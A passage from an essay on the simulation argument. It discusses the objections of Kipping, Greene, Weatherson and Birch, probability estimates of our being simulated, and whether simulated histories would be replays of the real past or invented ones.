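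The simulation argument starts by supposing that civilisations like ours can run simulations, yet it ends by placing us in a simulation where we probably cannot run our own. Kipping credits the physicist Sean Carroll with noticing this oddity. Bostrom also expects most simulated civilisations to run no simulations, because their simulators can stop them from using too much computing power or end the simulation when they begin to. (He adds that ending the simulation need not end the people inside it.) Someone who accepts the argument can therefore still believe that machines somewhere replay human history, but has much less reason to believe that our machines will.

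The risk of a shutdown might also discourage would-be simulators. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, building on work by Preston Greene, argues that no civilisation can be sure it is the original. If it creates conscious simulated people, they may create simulations of their own, until the layers overload the computer at the bottom or somebody lower down switches them off. Every civilisation that values its survival therefore has a reason not to create such people, which would make the second alternative true. Bostrom replies in his annotated bibliography, *The Simulation Argument*, that nearly all civilisations would have to act on this reason for that to follow. A tiny fraction that cared more about running simulations than about the risk could still create most people like us.

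This danger also depends on which part of the past the machines replay. No one in a simulation of Myddle from 1690 to 1710 will ever build a computer, so the simulation adds only one layer. Records and scans that nobody runs add no layers. A cautious machine might therefore replay Gough's lifetime but not the twenty-first century.

Bostrom thinks that if our machines started running ancestor simulations, this would be strong evidence against the first two alternatives, so we would have to conclude that we are simulated ourselves. In Kipping's tree, only one of the 101 civilisations that run replays is the original. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, also thinks we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not, but denies that running simulations must raise the odds. For example, if the original in Kipping's tree never let its replays run any of their own, a civilisation that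 succeeded in running one would have to be the original.

### From a fraction to a probability

Even if 99% of people like us are simulated, concluding that you should be 99% sure you are simulated takes a further step, which Bostrom calls a "bland indifference principle". He compares it to knowing that some percentage of the population carries a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. Until you are tested, it is reasonable to use that percentage as the probability that you carry it. He adds that if everyone bet according to the principle, almost everyone would win. And if you would be certain of being simulated when everyone is, your confidence should presumably approach certainty as the fraction of simulated people approaches 100%.

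The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts that there are many more simulated people than real ones but rejects this last step. According to *The Simulation Argument*, he examined four ways to understand the principle and found that none of them justified the step. Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misread it. Much depends on what counts as evidence. If evidence consists only of how things seem, Gough and his simulated counterparts have the same evidence. But if seeing a real church gives a man evidence that a simulated man lacks, the real Gough may be entitled to more confidence than his counterparts, although he could not prove this to anyone who doubted it.

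Another objection is that the same reasoning seems to lead to an absurd conclusion. Some theories of cosmology imply that long after the last stars have gone, random motion will very occasionally form a conscious brain, complete with false memories. Given unlimited time, such "Boltzmann brains" would outnumber both ordinary and simulated people, so by the same counting you would almost certainly be one. Crawford, whose paper Bostrom summarises in the same bibliography, concludes that something must be wrong with the counting. Bostrom thinks the fault may lie in the cosmology, and notes that cosmologists now mostly treat this result as a reason to reject any theory that leads to it.

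### Birch's charge of selective scepticism

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom trusts our evidence in one step of the argument and distrusts it in another. Bostrom relies on what scientists have learned about the physical limits of computing to show that posthumans could run huge numbers of simulations. But he can apply the indifference principle only by assuming that we can't tell from anything we observe whether we are simulated. On that assumption, seeing your own hands is no evidence that you have physical ones. Yet the evidence that you have hands seems at least as good as the evidence about planet-sized computers, so if the first is worthless because it might be simulated, the second is worthless for the same reason.

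Moravec had already accepted part of this in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, where he wrote that someone inside a simulation might work out its laws by patient experiment, but could not learn what sort of computer was running it, or even that there was one.

Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computing is sound and the original argument holds. So at least one of the three alternatives is true either way.

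Birch thinks a version of this answer proves less than Bostrom needs. Even if we are in a simulation, most people like us might not be, since the simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to run a single person. In Birch's view, the answer shows only that if we are not simulated, one of the three alternatives is true.

To show why this is not enough, he changes the DNA example. Someone tells you that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you know that only non-carriers reliably hear the correct figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to trust the 60%. If you do have such a reason, you know something about your own case and shouldn't simply go by the percentage. Either way, you have no grounds for putting your own chance of carrying the sequence at 60% or more.

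Birch argues that the computers we see do not set even a minimum on the simulators' computing power. A simulated machine cannot outperform the real one that runs it, but the simulators could give an engineer the experience of reading convincing calculations about a powerful machine without building a simulated one.

Birch is right that the argument cannot force a particular probability on someone who starts out confident of being real. But if that person also thinks advanced civilisations commonly survive and run many simulations, they have to accept the awkward conclusion that nearly everyone who ever felt equally sure of being real was wrong.

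Birch also says it would be reasonable to trust the physics while doubting whether we are simulated if real and simulated people had equally good evidence about the limits of computing. He sees no reason to expect this, because simulators could give their creations any physics they liked. But the forecast that machines will replay their actual past gives a reason. To keep twentieth-century history on course, they would have to let its physicists get the same results as the original ones. Birch's objection is therefore weaker against faithful replays than against invented worlds, which Moravec expected to be more common.

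### Just under one half

Popular accounts often skip the first two alternatives. Kipping quotes Elon Musk's remark that we have a one in a billion chance of being in "base reality", the level that nobody is simulating. That estimate could follow only if we already knew that civilisations run enormous numbers of simulations.

Kipping brings the uncertainty back in. He combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, on which nobody ever simulates conscious people, and compares it with the hypothesis that somebody does. Both hypotheses predict that we would find ourselves in a world that seems real, so this observation does not favour either, and he gives each a probability of one half. If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly not in one. If there are *S* simulated worlds and one original, the chance that we are in a simulated one is *S*/(*S* + 1). Overall,

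chance that we are simulated = ½ × *S*/(*S* + 1)

With one simulated world this is 25%, and with 99 it is 49.5%. It approaches 50% as *S* grows but never reaches it.

The result answers Musk well but Bostrom less well, because Bostrom never claimed that we are probably simulated. In 2003 he suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, which gives the simulation hypothesis about one third, less than Kipping's figure. The figures differ because Kipping counts extinction and lack of interest as one possibility and Bostrom counts them as two. Neither way of counting is obviously correct, so an even split is mostly a way to express ignorance. Kipping notes that one could start with less than one half for the simulation hypothesis because it is far more complicated.

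Readers with a view about what machines will want can replace the one half with their own probability. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom put the probability that we are in a simulation at about 20% in 2005, and Chalmers put it at about 25% in 2022. Bostrom now speaks only of a "substantial probability", partly because a number would suggest more precision than he has.

### Would it change how we should live?

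Bostrom thinks that, to a first approximation, people in a simulation should do what they would do anyway, such as brushing their teeth. According to the bibliography *The Simulation Argument*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people who might be simulated should, other things being equal, care less about others, live more for today and try to be entertaining. The bibliography also describes a paper which predicted that the simulators would probably end our simulation when the technology to create more simulations first became widely available, around 2050, and that plans for later dates were futile.

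Such advice depends on guesses about what the simulators want. An audience might reward entertaining behaviour, while a historian studying ordinary villagers would get better data if the villagers ignored the possibility that they were simulated. In a reply published in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), Bostrom says that the idea may have little practical importance at first, but could matter more as we learn about the simulators' likely motives.

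### Most replays would be invented

Moravec wrote that the present moment is most likely "a complete fabrication" that never happened physically, which goes further than saying that we are probably in a replay. He gave no calculation, but the motives discussed earlier give his claim some support, since anyone simulating history for research or entertainment would want many different histories rather than repeats of the real one.

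Moravec's prediction that machines will preserve the past by replaying it is in tension with his prediction that we are almost certainly simulated. One accurate replay would preserve the past, as far as any replay can. For us to be almost certainly simulated, there would have to be a very large number of replays, most of them variations. If the machines ran the true history once and then stopped, each of us would have an even chance of being the original.

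Suppose instead that they run a million histories, 1,000 of which follow the real one closely, and that every history contains somebody much like Gough. Such a man has about a one in a million chance of being the original and a one in 1,000 chance of living in a close copy. His parish therefore has a 99.9% chance of having no original. In that case, everyone he writes about, including his Humphrey Beddow, would be a new person whose life matters as much as anyone's, but creating them would not preserve anyone from the real past.

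Even in close copies, the machines would have to invent much of what ordinary people said and did, and they could invent the simulation's past too. They might start a replay in 2026 and give everyone memories and archives to match, in which case nobody would ever have written Gough's book. They might also simulate one person in full and surround them with shadow-people. Bostrom calculates that there would have to be about 100 billion times as many of these single-person simulations as complete ones before most simulated people lived in them. But simulating one mind takes only about a hundred-billionth of the computing needed for all of them. If shadow-people take almost no computing, which Bostrom doubts, machines that divided their resources equally between the two kinds of simulation would create about as many people in each.

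If we live in an invented history, the machines that run it are not our descendants, and their real ancestors may have been quite unlike us. Only the few replays that happened to match the machines' own past would preserve it. Where the evidence fits several replays equally well, the machines could not tell which ones were accurate.
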